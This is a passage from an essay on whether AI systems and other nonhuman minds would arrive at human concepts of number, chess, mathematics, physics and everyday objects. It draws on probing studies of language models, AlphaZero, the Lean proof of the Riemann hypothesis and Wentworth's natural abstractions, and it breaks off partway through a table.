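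Humans have the same rough sense, and it doesn't turn into exact arithmetic by itself. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues tested speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with number words only up to about five. They could compare and add large groups of dots nearly as well as French speakers, but did much worse when they had to give the exact answer to a problem such as six minus four. People seem to have developed exact arithmetic with the help of words, tallies or some other counting system, and the experiments on bees and crows don't show whether another species would ever invent such a system.

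### Numbers on a circle

Language models have exact numbers, and they learned them from human writing. A model first breaks text into pieces, which may be whole words, parts of words or numbers, and looks up a vector for each piece. In many models every number from 0 to 999 is a single piece with its own vector. The piece for 7 doesn't indicate that 7 comes after 6, so the model has to learn this from how people use the two numbers.

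*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared these vectors in eight models from three families. For each pair of models, the study compared the patterns of similarity among the numbers, then did the same for 1,000 random word pieces as a baseline. The numbers matched better than the random pieces in every pair, although Microsoft's Phi models matched the others less closely.

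The models also shared an arrangement in which the vectors repeat at regular intervals. For example, the digits 0 to 9 can sit around a circle, 36 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock. If the number *n* is at an angle of 36 × *n* degrees, 10 lands on 0, 11 lands on 1, and so on, so a number's position gives its last digit. Adding a number then means turning around the circle. Adding 5 is a half turn, which leads from 7 to 2, the last digit of 12.

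This circle has a period of 10, because it repeats every ten numbers. A circle with a period of 2 has only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd. A circle with a period of 5 gives the remainder after dividing by 5. Together these two identify the last digit, just as the circle of ten does. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers 7 and 907 share the same position on all three circles, but they are in different places on a circle with a period of 1,000. That circle locates a number roughly, and the shorter ones fill in the details. A network can store many such circles in one vector.

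Štefánik and colleagues calculated how strongly each period featured in each model, and the lists of the 63 strongest were identical across all the models. They found no comparable agreement for the random word pieces. They also used probes built from waves of this kind to recover numbers from the models' inner layers as the models processed ordinary sentences about topics such as cooking and medicine. In most cases, the probes identified more than 90 percent of the numbers correctly.

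Separately trained language models agree more closely about numbers than about most words, both in their answers and in their inner workings. They may agree less with people than with each other. People tend to picture numbers in a row from small to large, and few of us add as the models do, by a process like turning a dial.

### Why 2, 5 and 10?

The number 10 has no special role in arithmetic, so if the circles came from the nature of numbers, periods of 7 or 9 should work equally well. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined a much wider range of systems, from recent language models to GloVe, a simple 2014 method that makes word vectors by counting which words occur together. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in all of them.

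Fu and colleagues found the same periods without any model, in a list of how often each number from 0 to 999 appeared in a large collection of web pages. The periods are presumably there because people write 50 and 200 far more often than 47 and 203. A system could therefore pick up the pattern just by registering which numbers are common, without learning anything about how numbers work.

To find out which systems had learned more than that, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about the same size on the same text, then trained probes to read a number's remainder from its vector. A probe scored 0 if it did no better than guessing and 100 if it was perfect. Probes on a transformer scored 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit. Probes on an LSTM, an older design, scored about 0 on both, even though the LSTM's period of 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

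A network's representation of numbers can have a strong period even when the remainder can't be read from it. Suppose a network places each number on a line, at its last digit plus one hundredth of its number of tens. Then 3, 13 and 23 sit at 3, 3.01 and 3.02, well apart from 4, so position gives the last digit. If the network instead adds the full number of tens, 4, 13 and 22 all sit at 4. In both cases the numbers ending in 4 are on average one step beyond the numbers ending in 3, so the period of 10 is equally strong. But in the second case the groups overlap so much that position no longer gives the last digit. Fu and colleagues proved that a period is necessary for reading remainders in this way but not sufficient.

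Comparisons of networks that rely on visible patterns, including the general measures of convergence, can mislead. Two systems can share a pattern because both reflect how often people write certain numbers, even though only one of them may have a representation of numbers that it can use to calculate.

The transformer had learned something more useful than frequencies, but it too came from human writing. Fu and colleagues altered the training text in several ways and looked at the score for the last digit:

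- With the original text, the score was 85.
- When each passage contained at most one number, so that the network could learn only from the surrounding words, it was 45.
- When they swapped the numbers in each passage for those of another passage, which kept runs of numbers intact but separated them from the words that belonged with them, it was 29.
- When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how common each number was, it fell to chance.

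The periods of 2, 5 and 10 persisted through all of this. In every version, probes for the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9 did little better than guessing. The networks had learned few remainders beyond those that matter to people who count in tens.

### Training on addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights on nothing but sums. The training data contained no prices, dates or recipes, so whatever the networks had in common should have come from arithmetic or from the way the sums were written.

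In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the network received them in blocks of three. To add 456,789 and 111,456, it has to add 789 and 456, write 245 and carry 1. Each block returns to 0 after 999, so the network has to handle a cycle of 1,000. Both training procedures tested led to the same periods, and probes could almost perfectly read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, all of which divide 1,000.

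In another version, no number or sum was above 999, so each was a single symbol and nothing had to be carried. This is about as close as the experiments came to arithmetic without a notation, because the symbols were arbitrary names for quantities. The networks' representations differed depending on the training procedure and the random starting weights, and the probes detected no remainders.

A further test used six-digit sums in three different bases.

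| Base in which the sums were written | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|
| 10 (2 × 5) | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 (3 × 5) | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) | none |

Fu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the factors of each base. A sum in base 10 splits into two smaller, independent problems, one about odd and even and the other about remainders after dividing by 5. A sum in base 15 splits in the same way, using remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5. But 16 has no two factors that are independent in this sense, so a sum in base 16 can't be split this way.

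The periods that language models share are therefore inherited from people, who write numbers in base 10 because they have ten fingers. A species that used base 15 would presumably build machines with periods of 3, 5 and 15. The strategy of splitting a problem by its factors is more likely to be independent of humans, since it appeared in networks that had seen no human text, in a base that people don't use. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported something similar. They trained a small transformer to add numbers that start again from 0 after 112, and found that it placed the numbers on circles and added by rotation. Mathematicians had known for centuries that this works, but the network learned it without seeing their work.

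Even so, the strategy appeared only where the task contained a cycle. Addition alone determined the right answers but not how the numbers had to be represented. Similarly, the two boys in Benacerraf's example could agree on every sum while disagreeing about what the number 3 is. For a structuralist, that agreement is enough for them to share arithmetic. But if two minds that do arithmetic had similar inner workings, the similarity would mainly be evidence about how they write their numbers.

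### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a cleaner test of whether a machine reaches human concepts on its own. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games, so anything it has in common with grandmasters didn't come from studying them. It began with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network that judges positions and suggests moves with a search that looks ahead.

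Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to search AlphaZero's network at many stages of its training for concepts that chess players use, such as material (who has the more valuable pieces), king safety, mobility and threats. They found many of them. The easiest cases prove little, since a probe could compute material from the bare position by counting pieces. The more interesting finding is that the network came to represent concepts such as threats of checkmate, which depend on how the pieces interact.

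The researchers also measured how much each piece contributed to the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training the values made no sense. Later they settled close to those that beginners learn from books, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Material was the first human concept to explain the network's judgments, and king safety and mobility became important later. Human beginners tend to learn them in the same order.

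Recorded human chess began with a narrow choice of first moves, mostly the king's pawn, and became more varied over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero started by trying every first move and then narrowed its choice. Separate training runs of AlphaZero also settled on different replies in one well-known opening.

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. Their procedure had several steps:

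1. Collect positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and find a pattern of activity in the network that distinguishes the better lines from the worse.
2. Check that the pattern is teachable, by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and seeing whether the student then chooses better moves in new positions.
3. Check that the pattern is new, by comparing how well patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's games can reproduce it.
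4. Give the surviving examples to people.

Four of the world's leading grandmasters each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried a new set built on the same concepts. All four did better on the new set. Many of AlphaZero's moves broke rules of thumb that strong players follow, for example by giving up material for a long-term advantage or moving a piece back to an apparently worse square.

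With only four players and no comparison group, the experiment can't establish how much anyone learned. The method also discarded any concept that another copy of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already proved teachable. AlphaZero may have other concepts that nobody could explain to us. Still, the experiment is a small example of what message designers hoped for, in which one mind learns a concept from a very different one by studying well-chosen cases, without a shared language.

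AlphaZero independently arrived at a value of about nine pawns for a queen, as people had, but they agree because they play the same game, which people invented. The queen has that value because of how the rules let it move, so an extraterrestrial who took up chess would probably reach the same estimate. That doesn't mean the extraterrestrial would have any use for our other concepts, most of which don't have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

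### A disproof that people could read

Mathematics has strict rules, as chess does, but mathematicians also choose what to study. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous problems that human mathematicians had chosen.

Paul Erdős posed one of them in 1946. If *n* points are placed on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a large square grid with neighbours one unit apart, almost every point has four partners, which makes about 2*n* pairs. In a denser grid, where five steps make one unit, almost every point has twelve partners, which makes about 6*n* pairs. Four of the twelve are straight along the rows and columns, and the other eight are three steps one way and four steps the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Other spacings give even more pairs, and if the spacing is chosen to suit the size of the grid, the number of pairs slowly outgrows any fixed multiple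 of *n* as the grid grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. He thought that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough. In May 2026 an AI system disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, suitable arrangements have more than *n* raised to that exponent pairs, however large *n* gets. The disproof was an ordinary written argument that mathematicians could follow to learn why Erdős had been wrong.

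### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in a very different form. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the primes are spread, and the mathematician Kit Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that it says they never stray too far from the expected pattern. Roughly, the error in a standard formula for counting primes never grows much faster than the square root of the number one has counted up to. The formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million and there are 78,498, so the error is 130, while the square root of a million is 1,000. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis being true.

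On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a computer to check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that it filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. No paper accompanied it. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real one was 60,000.

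The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves that statement and not some other, and that the proof is valid. They checked the proof's validity with several programs written by different people. Two of these programs come with a proof that they can't accept an invalid proof.

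Mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but they didn't know much about why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". At first, people could make out an outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first, which contains nearly all the difficulty and mystery, puts a limit on certain sums over the primes. The second uses fairly standard methods to turn that limit into a fact about where a related function, the zeta function, can equal zero. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to complete the proof.

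### Is a proof that nobody understands a proof?

Someone can share a theorem without sharing an understanding of it. If a proof certificate established the Riemann hypothesis, anyone who accepted the certificate could use the result in further proofs and would draw the same conclusions from it as anyone else. To share an understanding, they would also need to see which ideas make it true, what would go wrong without each one, and where else those ideas might work.

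The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to provide the second kind of sharing. Proofs have traditionally been things that people can understand and pass on to each other. A mathematician who follows a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because she can check the reasoning herself. Someone who believes a theorem because a program accepted 17 million lines of Lean code can't check it this way. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should be intelligible and shareable and should give people insight, and that the Lean code meets none of these requirements.

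They are right about what is missing, but it seems better to say that the theorem has a proof that people don't yet understand. They themselves say that the standard explanation of why readable proofs are convincing is that someone could in principle convert them into complete formal ones. The Riemann proof is already in that form. Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written by another mathematician for human readers. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, with the help of AI agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements, and that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

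A proof can also become intelligible later. Within five days a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 300,000 lines, with a compact version of 76,000. Rubinstein, a number theorist, directed several AI models in drafting a 265-page guide in the style of an ordinary paper. The guide was unfinished, and its central inequality depended on thirteen assumptions it didn't prove. McBurnett also cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who argued before the Riemann result that the most valuable work is to give a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof".

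De Toffoli and Duede's condition also raises the question of who has to understand a proof. An extraterrestrial with a better memory might read the 300,000 lines as easily as we read a textbook, and find the proofs in our textbooks too sketchy to count. If a proof must be intelligible to its readers, the two species could agree on every theorem and still disagree about which ones had been proved. Lean avoids this disagreement because checking a formal proof requires only following rules. Gödel's method of turning proofs into whole numbers would let an extraterrestrial check one too. It would then share our theorem as Buzzard did in November, without knowing why it was true.

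### Whose mathematics is it?

None of these proofs is evidence that a machine would arrive at our mathematics by itself. Claude learned from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. Riemann asked the question in 1859. Alpöge, who knows the field, spent months guiding the search, though he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean code builds on Mathlib, where people had already defined the primes, the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis.

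The methods were mostly human as well. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, notes that as far as mathematicians could tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, although many had expected it would. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further than a person could. If that is right, Claude surpassed us by using our concepts better, not by replacing them. Alpöge took the difficulty of the proof as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

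This similarity is inherited from human mathematics, even though the theorems are new. The mathematical counterpart of AlphaZero would be a system that started with some axioms and rules of inference, but no human theorems or definitions, and chose for itself what to prove. Researchers could then check whether it had defined prime numbers.

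## Would it describe the physical world with our physics?

Mathematicians can choose what to study, but physical theories have to fit the universe, which any extraterrestrials would share with us. The astronomer Carl Sagan therefore expected science and mathematics to be the common ground between any two civilisations that exchanged messages. Devito (2010) claims more modestly in *Alien Mathematics* that both sides will probably share the mathematics that applies to physics and astronomy.

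The physicist Daniel Whiteson guessed on the podcast Mindscape that 95 percent of his department would expect extraterrestrials to use quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. His colleagues imagine that within 20 minutes of landing the visitors would be at the blackboard "talking about Lagrangians", a kind of formula that physicists use to describe motion. Whiteson is less sure, because he thinks a species with different senses might find other explanations natural and would stop asking questions at a different point.

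### Rescher's case for a different science

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher calls Sagan's reasoning the "one world, one science" argument and rejects it. In *Epistemology* (Rescher, 2003), he counts any inquiry as science if it aims to explain, predict and control nature, whatever it concludes. We still regard the theories of the earliest Greek philosophers as the start of our science, for example, even though they look very little like modern physics. He argues that extraterrestrials could be subject to the same laws of nature as us and still develop a science with different mathematics, interests and concepts.

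A nonhuman science might use mathematics that compares things without measuring them, so that its physicists could tell that one stone was heavier than another but not by how much. The subjects it studied would depend on how its inventors lived. Porpoises might know a great deal about flowing water and nothing about crystals, while creatures like moles might never think of studying light. Humans took up astronomy partly because we live on the surface of a planet, have eyes, and need to know when to plant crops. To show how concepts can differ, Rescher compares the ancient physician Galen, who explained illness by bodily fluids called humours, with Pasteur, who explained it by bacteria, and whose theory was hardly about the same things as Galen's.

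Rescher accepts that anyone who asks the same question about nature will get the same answer. But he expects other species to ask different questions, just as a botanist, a woodcarver and a chemist would each describe a piece of driftwood differently.

He also attempts an estimate, multiplying 10^20 habitable planets by a series of guessed probabilities to get ten million civilisations with some kind of science. He puts the chance that any one of them has our kind at no better than one in many thousands. He offers the calculation only as a suggestion, and the last figure adds nothing to his argument because it only restates his conclusion as a number.

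Differences in interests seem real but not very deep. A botanist and a chemist don't contradict each other, and either could learn the other's field. Humans can't sense radio waves, yet we learned about them, and intelligent moles could presumably learn about light. A difference in concepts would be more serious, because two species might study the same falling stone and not recognise each other's explanations. Galen and Pasteur explained disease differently, but they are a poor example, since Galen was largely wrong about its causes and doctors eventually gave up his theory.

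*Science is indeed special*, in Physics Today, imagines a "Planet Q" whose inhabitants experience all change as sudden quantum jumps. Their mathematics has no smooth curves, which would puzzle them, yet they have used it to build advanced technology. Our basic equation of quantum mechanics would also surprise them, because it leaves out the jumps. Neither their physics nor ours is simply wrong, and both civilizations have working machines.

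### Does working technology force agreement?

The usual reply to Rescher is that anyone who can send a radio message must have got some physics right. The philosopher André Kukla objected that animals might evolve organs for sending and receiving radio waves without knowing any physics. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), a blog post about Kukla's paper, answers that this objection doesn't extend to sending signals between stars. That seems right, but knowing how to build something is different from knowing why it works. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?* asks whether starships might be like swords, which people made long before they had a science of metals.

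Rescher argues more generally that a creature can learn by trial and error only if most of its errors don't kill it. So any world in which intelligence evolves must be one where partly wrong beliefs often work well enough. If a species has working technology, we can infer only that its mistakes are too small to matter for that technology. For example, engineers still plan most space flights with Newton's theory of gravity, although Einstein's replaced it a century ago.

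Kukla raised a further objection, which he called the selection problem. Even if two species had similar concepts and made no mistakes, each would know only some of the truths about nature, and the two sets might not overlap. He thought we had no grounds for calling this either likely or unlikely. The blog post replies that human physics now covers everything from particles to galaxies, so any other science must deal with things at scales we have also studied. A theory that predicts those things well must capture some of their structure. This is a good answer to Kukla, but two theories can capture the same structure with different concepts, as human physics shows.

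### One spring, three descriptions

A weight of mass *m* slides back and forth without friction on a spring of stiffness *k*. Its distance from the resting point is *x* and its velocity is *v*. Physicists can describe its motion in at least three ways.

Newton's description is about force. The spring pulls the weight back with a force of −*kx*, and force equals mass times acceleration.

William Rowan Hamilton's version of mechanics uses total energy, which here is the energy of motion, *mv*²/2, plus the energy stored in the spring, *kx*²/2. Hamilton wrote the energy of motion in terms of momentum, which here is *mv*. His rule is that the rate at which momentum falls over time equals the rate at which total energy would rise with distance if momentum stayed the same.

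Joseph-Louis Lagrange's description uses the same two energies but subtracts the second from the first to get the Lagrangian, *mv*²/2 − *kx*²/2. The weight moves from one place to another in a given time along a path for which a tiny change would make practically no difference to the Lagrangian added up along the way. For the spring, this means that momentum changes with time at the same rate as the Lagrangian changes with distance.

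Here is what each description implies when *m* and *k* are both 1, the weight is at *x* = 3 and its velocity is 4.

| Description | Main quantity | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | Force: −3 | −3 divided by a mass of 1 is −3 |
| Hamilton | Total energy: 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 | The energy rises by 3 per unit of distance, so momentum falls by 3 per second |
| Lagrange | Lagrangian: 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 | The Lagrangian falls by 3 per unit of distance, so momentum falls by 3 per second |

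Newton's, Hamilton's and Lagrange's descriptions of a weight on a spring agree for every position and velocity, so nobody could find out which is right by watching the spring. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one theory. Newton's description uses the pull on the weight at a given moment. Hamilton's uses a quantity that stays the same throughout, with no mention of a pull, and Lagrange's compares whole journeys. If two species each had a different one of these descriptions, they would agree on every prediction but explain the motion differently.

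A physicist can translate between Newton's, Lagrange's and Hamilton's descriptions of mechanics, so this kind of difference is fairly harmless. But the choice still affects what a species finds easy to discover next. Friction is easier to add to Newton's description than to the other two. Physicists built quantum mechanics largely on Hamilton's description, and modern particle physics largely on Lagrange's.

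### Choosing among 172 terms

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, tested which description a neural network would settle on if it had a choice. Their network predicts how an object in a simulated system will accelerate, in four steps:

1. It receives the object's position and velocity.
2. From these it calculates a single number, *S*, which plays a role like that of energy. The network learns for itself how *S* should depend on position and velocity, and it learns a separate *S* for each system.
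3. A fixed procedure works out how steeply *S* changes with position and velocity, and how those slopes themselves change. It combines the results in many ways to produce 172 candidate terms.
4. A final layer gives each term a weight and adds them up to get the acceleration. The weights are the same for all systems, so the network needs one rule that works for both a spring and a planet.

A single term gives Hamilton's answer if *S* is the total energy, and two terms give Lagrange's if *S* is the Lagrangian. Most other choices of weights would give a theory that no human has used.

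The researchers first trained the network on a spring alone. It predicted the motion well, but 42 terms had significant weights when one would have been enough. For a spring, many of the 172 terms are multiples of the position, so the network was doing something like writing −*x* as −*x*/2 − *x*/3 − *x*/6. The 42 terms were strongly correlated, and the researchers concluded that they mainly represented one theory.

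The researchers then added a pendulum, an object moving under gravity, a spring moving fast enough for Einstein's relativity to matter, and two systems they had invented. They trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some networks that had learned the spring failed on the pendulum or on gravity, so their theories had fitted only the earlier cases. One network they followed closely went from using 20 terms for the spring to 6 as it learned three more systems, dropping terms that worked for one system but not for the others.

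When the networks had learned only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 percent of them had an *S* that resembled the total energy, as in Hamilton's description. Once the researchers added gravity and the later systems, *S* more often resembled the Lagrangian.

The designers had made Lagrange's description easier to reach, which weakens any support Whiteson's colleagues might take from this result. They supplied velocities, which Lagrange's equations use directly. Hamilton's equations need momentum, which is no longer proportional to velocity when relativity matters. The researchers give this as one reason for the shift. If they had supplied momentum instead, the networks might have kept using Hamilton's description. They also decided in advance that a single energy-like number should govern each system, and made sure that the 172 terms included the ones Hamilton and Lagrange needed.

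The shift wasn't always clear, either. After six systems, the networks still used more than six terms, and finding Lagrange's two among them took further analysis. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the networks' terms for the fast spring matched Lagrange's at 0.9999 and Hamilton's almost as well, at 0.9995. The difference was much larger for a double pendulum, with 0.97 for Lagrange's terms and 0.73 for Hamilton's.

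### Good orbits, wrong force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their network much less help. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen before.

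Newton explained such orbits with a force proportional to the planet's mass times the sun's mass, divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything similar, the researchers trained it a little further to report the force on each planet. A network that already relied on forces should have learned this from a few examples, but the researchers' network gave poor answers.

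The researchers then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers on each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. Only two of the five included distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

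The comparison is a little unfair to the network. The force depends on the planet's mass, and very little about that mass can be inferred from positions, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same orbit. But the network could have calculated the distances from the positions, and it mostly failed to use those distances.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to output the state of the board. The output board was often wrong, but it frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned as much about the board as their task required. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment that used probes to find the board in a network's activity, because a network may encode something without relying on it when it learns a new task.

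### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's force

Ziming Liu, who had worked on the 172-term experiment, later helped investigate why the orbit network had failed. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how the network received positions. Vafa's group had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 strips, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every strip its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring strips were no more closely related than any other two. By the end, the network had learned only roughly which strips were close together. Without an accurate measure of distance, it could hardly have found a force that depends on it.

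Liu and colleagues changed the set-up so that it included three general assumptions about the world.

- **Nearby places are alike.** They gave the network ordinary coordinates, so that it didn't have to work out which positions were close together.
- **Small errors shouldn't grow.** A network that predicts one step at a time feeds its own mistakes into the next prediction, and its planets soon fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct for this.
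- **The next moment depends on the present, not on the distant past.** They limited how many earlier positions the network could use.

The first two changes produced good predictions but not Newton's physics. A network that could use the last 100 positions came closer to the physics of Johannes Kepler, who discovered in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses. Probes could read the ellipse's length, width and orientation from the network's activity with a score of 0.998 out of 1, compared with about 0.9 for the force. When the researchers let the network use only two positions, the scores reversed, to about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

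A network given only two positions of a planet has to calculate the force on it, or something very like it, to predict the next position. The difference between the two positions is how far the planet moved in the last interval. If nothing pulled on the planet, it would move the same distance again in the same direction. Instead it ends up slightly closer to the sun than that, by an amount proportional to the force per unit of mass. Limiting the network to two positions therefore comes close to giving it the concept of force. The researchers also chose two because they already knew that Newton's equations need two.

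The network with Kepler's ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one with Newton's forces, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. A learner whose only goal was to predict these orbits would therefore have had no reason to switch to forces. The ellipses were also correct in this simulated world, where each sun had only one planet. Real planets pull on one another and stray from their ellipses. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune by working out what was pulling Uranus off course, which they could not have done with ellipses alone.

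The network recovered only part of Newton's law. Every sun in the simulation had the same mass, so the network could get the force right without representing mass. It also started with a map centred on the sun, whereas Kepler had to work from observations made on a moving Earth.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could find only what they already knew to look for. They tested for forces and ellipses, so they would probably have missed any third set of concepts a network used. This is a serious limitation when asking whether a nonhuman mind would have a different physics, because a test for our concepts can't reveal what the mind has instead.

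### Fifty-nine models of matter

Springs and orbits are very simple systems. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 networks that chemists and biologists use to model molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in the positions of atoms in space, others chemical structures written as strings of letters, and others the sequence of a protein's building blocks. A few were general language models.

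For materials like those in the training data, the models that predicted energy more accurately also had representations closer to the best model's. The weak models differed from the best one and from each other, as the weak image networks had in the first study of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Representations matched more closely between models given strings and models given atoms' positions than they had between language models and image networks, though the two comparisons used different data.

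One exception, the MACE-OFF family of models, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them quite differently from the other good models. It also did much worse than one of those models on a more varied collection of molecules. Like the networks that mastered the spring and then failed on the pendulum, it seems to have found a method that predicts well only in a narrow area.

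The researchers also tested the models on molecules very different from the materials most of them were trained on. Nearly all made poor predictions, yet their representations contained almost the same information, though not much of it. Two minds can therefore share a representation because both lack the concepts that would tell things apart, just as people who can't read music might agree that two different scores look alike. Models with the same training data were most alike on familiar matter, while those with the same design were most alike on unfamiliar matter.

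Some of the agreement among the better models comes from a human theory of matter, so it doesn't by itself show that they were converging on matter as it really is. Many of them learned from energies and forces that people had calculated using an approximate form of quantum mechanics. The designers of some models had also built in the principle that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. The principle is true, and extraterrestrials may well know it, but these models didn't discover it.

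### What would lead extraterrestrials to our concepts?

In all these experiments, good predictions came much more easily than the concepts physicists use to explain them. Babylonian astronomers likewise predicted eclipses from numerical cycles, without any idea that a force held the Moon in its orbit. So we shouldn't infer much about extraterrestrials' concepts from their ability to predict what we predict.

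A species is more likely to share our physical concepts if it has to solve a wide range of problems. If it only watched the sky, it might keep using cycles or ellipses forever, but if it also built pumps, bridges and spacecraft, it would do better with a few concepts that worked for all of them, and most of the alternatives would fail somewhere. Rescher saw that a single working machine is weak evidence that its makers share our concepts. A whole industrial civilisation is stronger evidence, and so gives a better argument from technology than the usual one.

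Extraterrestrials would also need assumptions like those Liu and colleagues supplied. Any creature that moves around has good reason to treat nearby places as alike. It is less certain to assume that the next moment depends only on the present. Minsky argued that limited resources shape how any intelligence thinks. A creature with a poor memory might have to predict from the present alone, which would lead it to explain motion with forces. One that could easily remember a hundred past positions would get better predictions from ellipses, at least for objects that move in them.

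Even then, nothing in these experiments suggests that a species must prefer Newton's description to Hamilton's or Lagrange's. It seems safer to expect agreement on quantities common to all three, such as mass, distance and time. If so, the designers of Cosmic Call chose well when they introduced matter with the ratio of two masses. But the experiments provide little direct evidence about mass. In the basic spring problem, the mass was always 1. In the orbit problems, every sun had the same mass, and a planet's mass was nearly impossible to work out.

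## Would it divide the world into the same everyday things?

Mass, distance and time are central to physics, but most people spend more of their day thinking about trees, cups, illnesses and other people. None of these everyday things appears in the laws of physics, so a learner that had mastered mechanics could in principle treat a forest as a great many atoms and never single out a tree.

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks that it would single out the tree. He described his natural abstraction hypothesis in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. It makes three claims:

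- Most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference far away, so a short summary can hold nearly everything that matters elsewhere.
- Many different learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries.
- Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

Wentworth gives the example of the water bottle beside him. It contained more than 10^23 particles, but six numbers were enough to describe its position and orientation, and a few more described the lid. He calls such a summary a natural abstraction if many different learners would find it useful.

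He supports the first claim with a result he calls the telephone theorem, which applies to any world where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, information can reach a distant place only by passing through every step in between. A signal that lost 1 percent of its strength at each step would have less than a twenty-thousandth of it left after 1,000 steps. So only information that each step preserves almost perfectly matters far away.

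For the other two claims, he points to how quickly babies learn words. A million black or white dots can form 2^1,000,000 different pictures, and "apple" could in principle apply to any set of them. A baby with no preference among these sets would need a label for nearly every picture. Real babies need only one or two examples, so they must already treat very few sets as likely meanings. But babies could have these preferences because their brains are like those of the adults who named the apple, in which case the preferences would tell us little about a learner with a different kind of brain.

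### A thousand flips of a bent coin

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the idea precise. A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A latent is natural for a system if it meets two conditions. Anyone who knows the latent can learn nothing more about one part of the system by looking at another, and a learner who doesn't know it can work it out from any large enough part.

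Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times, and the first 500 flips include 350 heads. A person who saw those flips but didn't know the coin's bias would expect about 350 heads in the second half too, and would usually be right to within 30. A person who already knew that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time would have expected 350 anyway, so seeing the first half would not improve their prediction. The coin's bias therefore meets the first condition. It also roughly meets the second, because either half gives a good estimate of it. Other ways of summarising the flips fail at least one condition.

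| Summary | Can you work it out from either half? | Does knowing it make the halves independent? |
|---|---|---|
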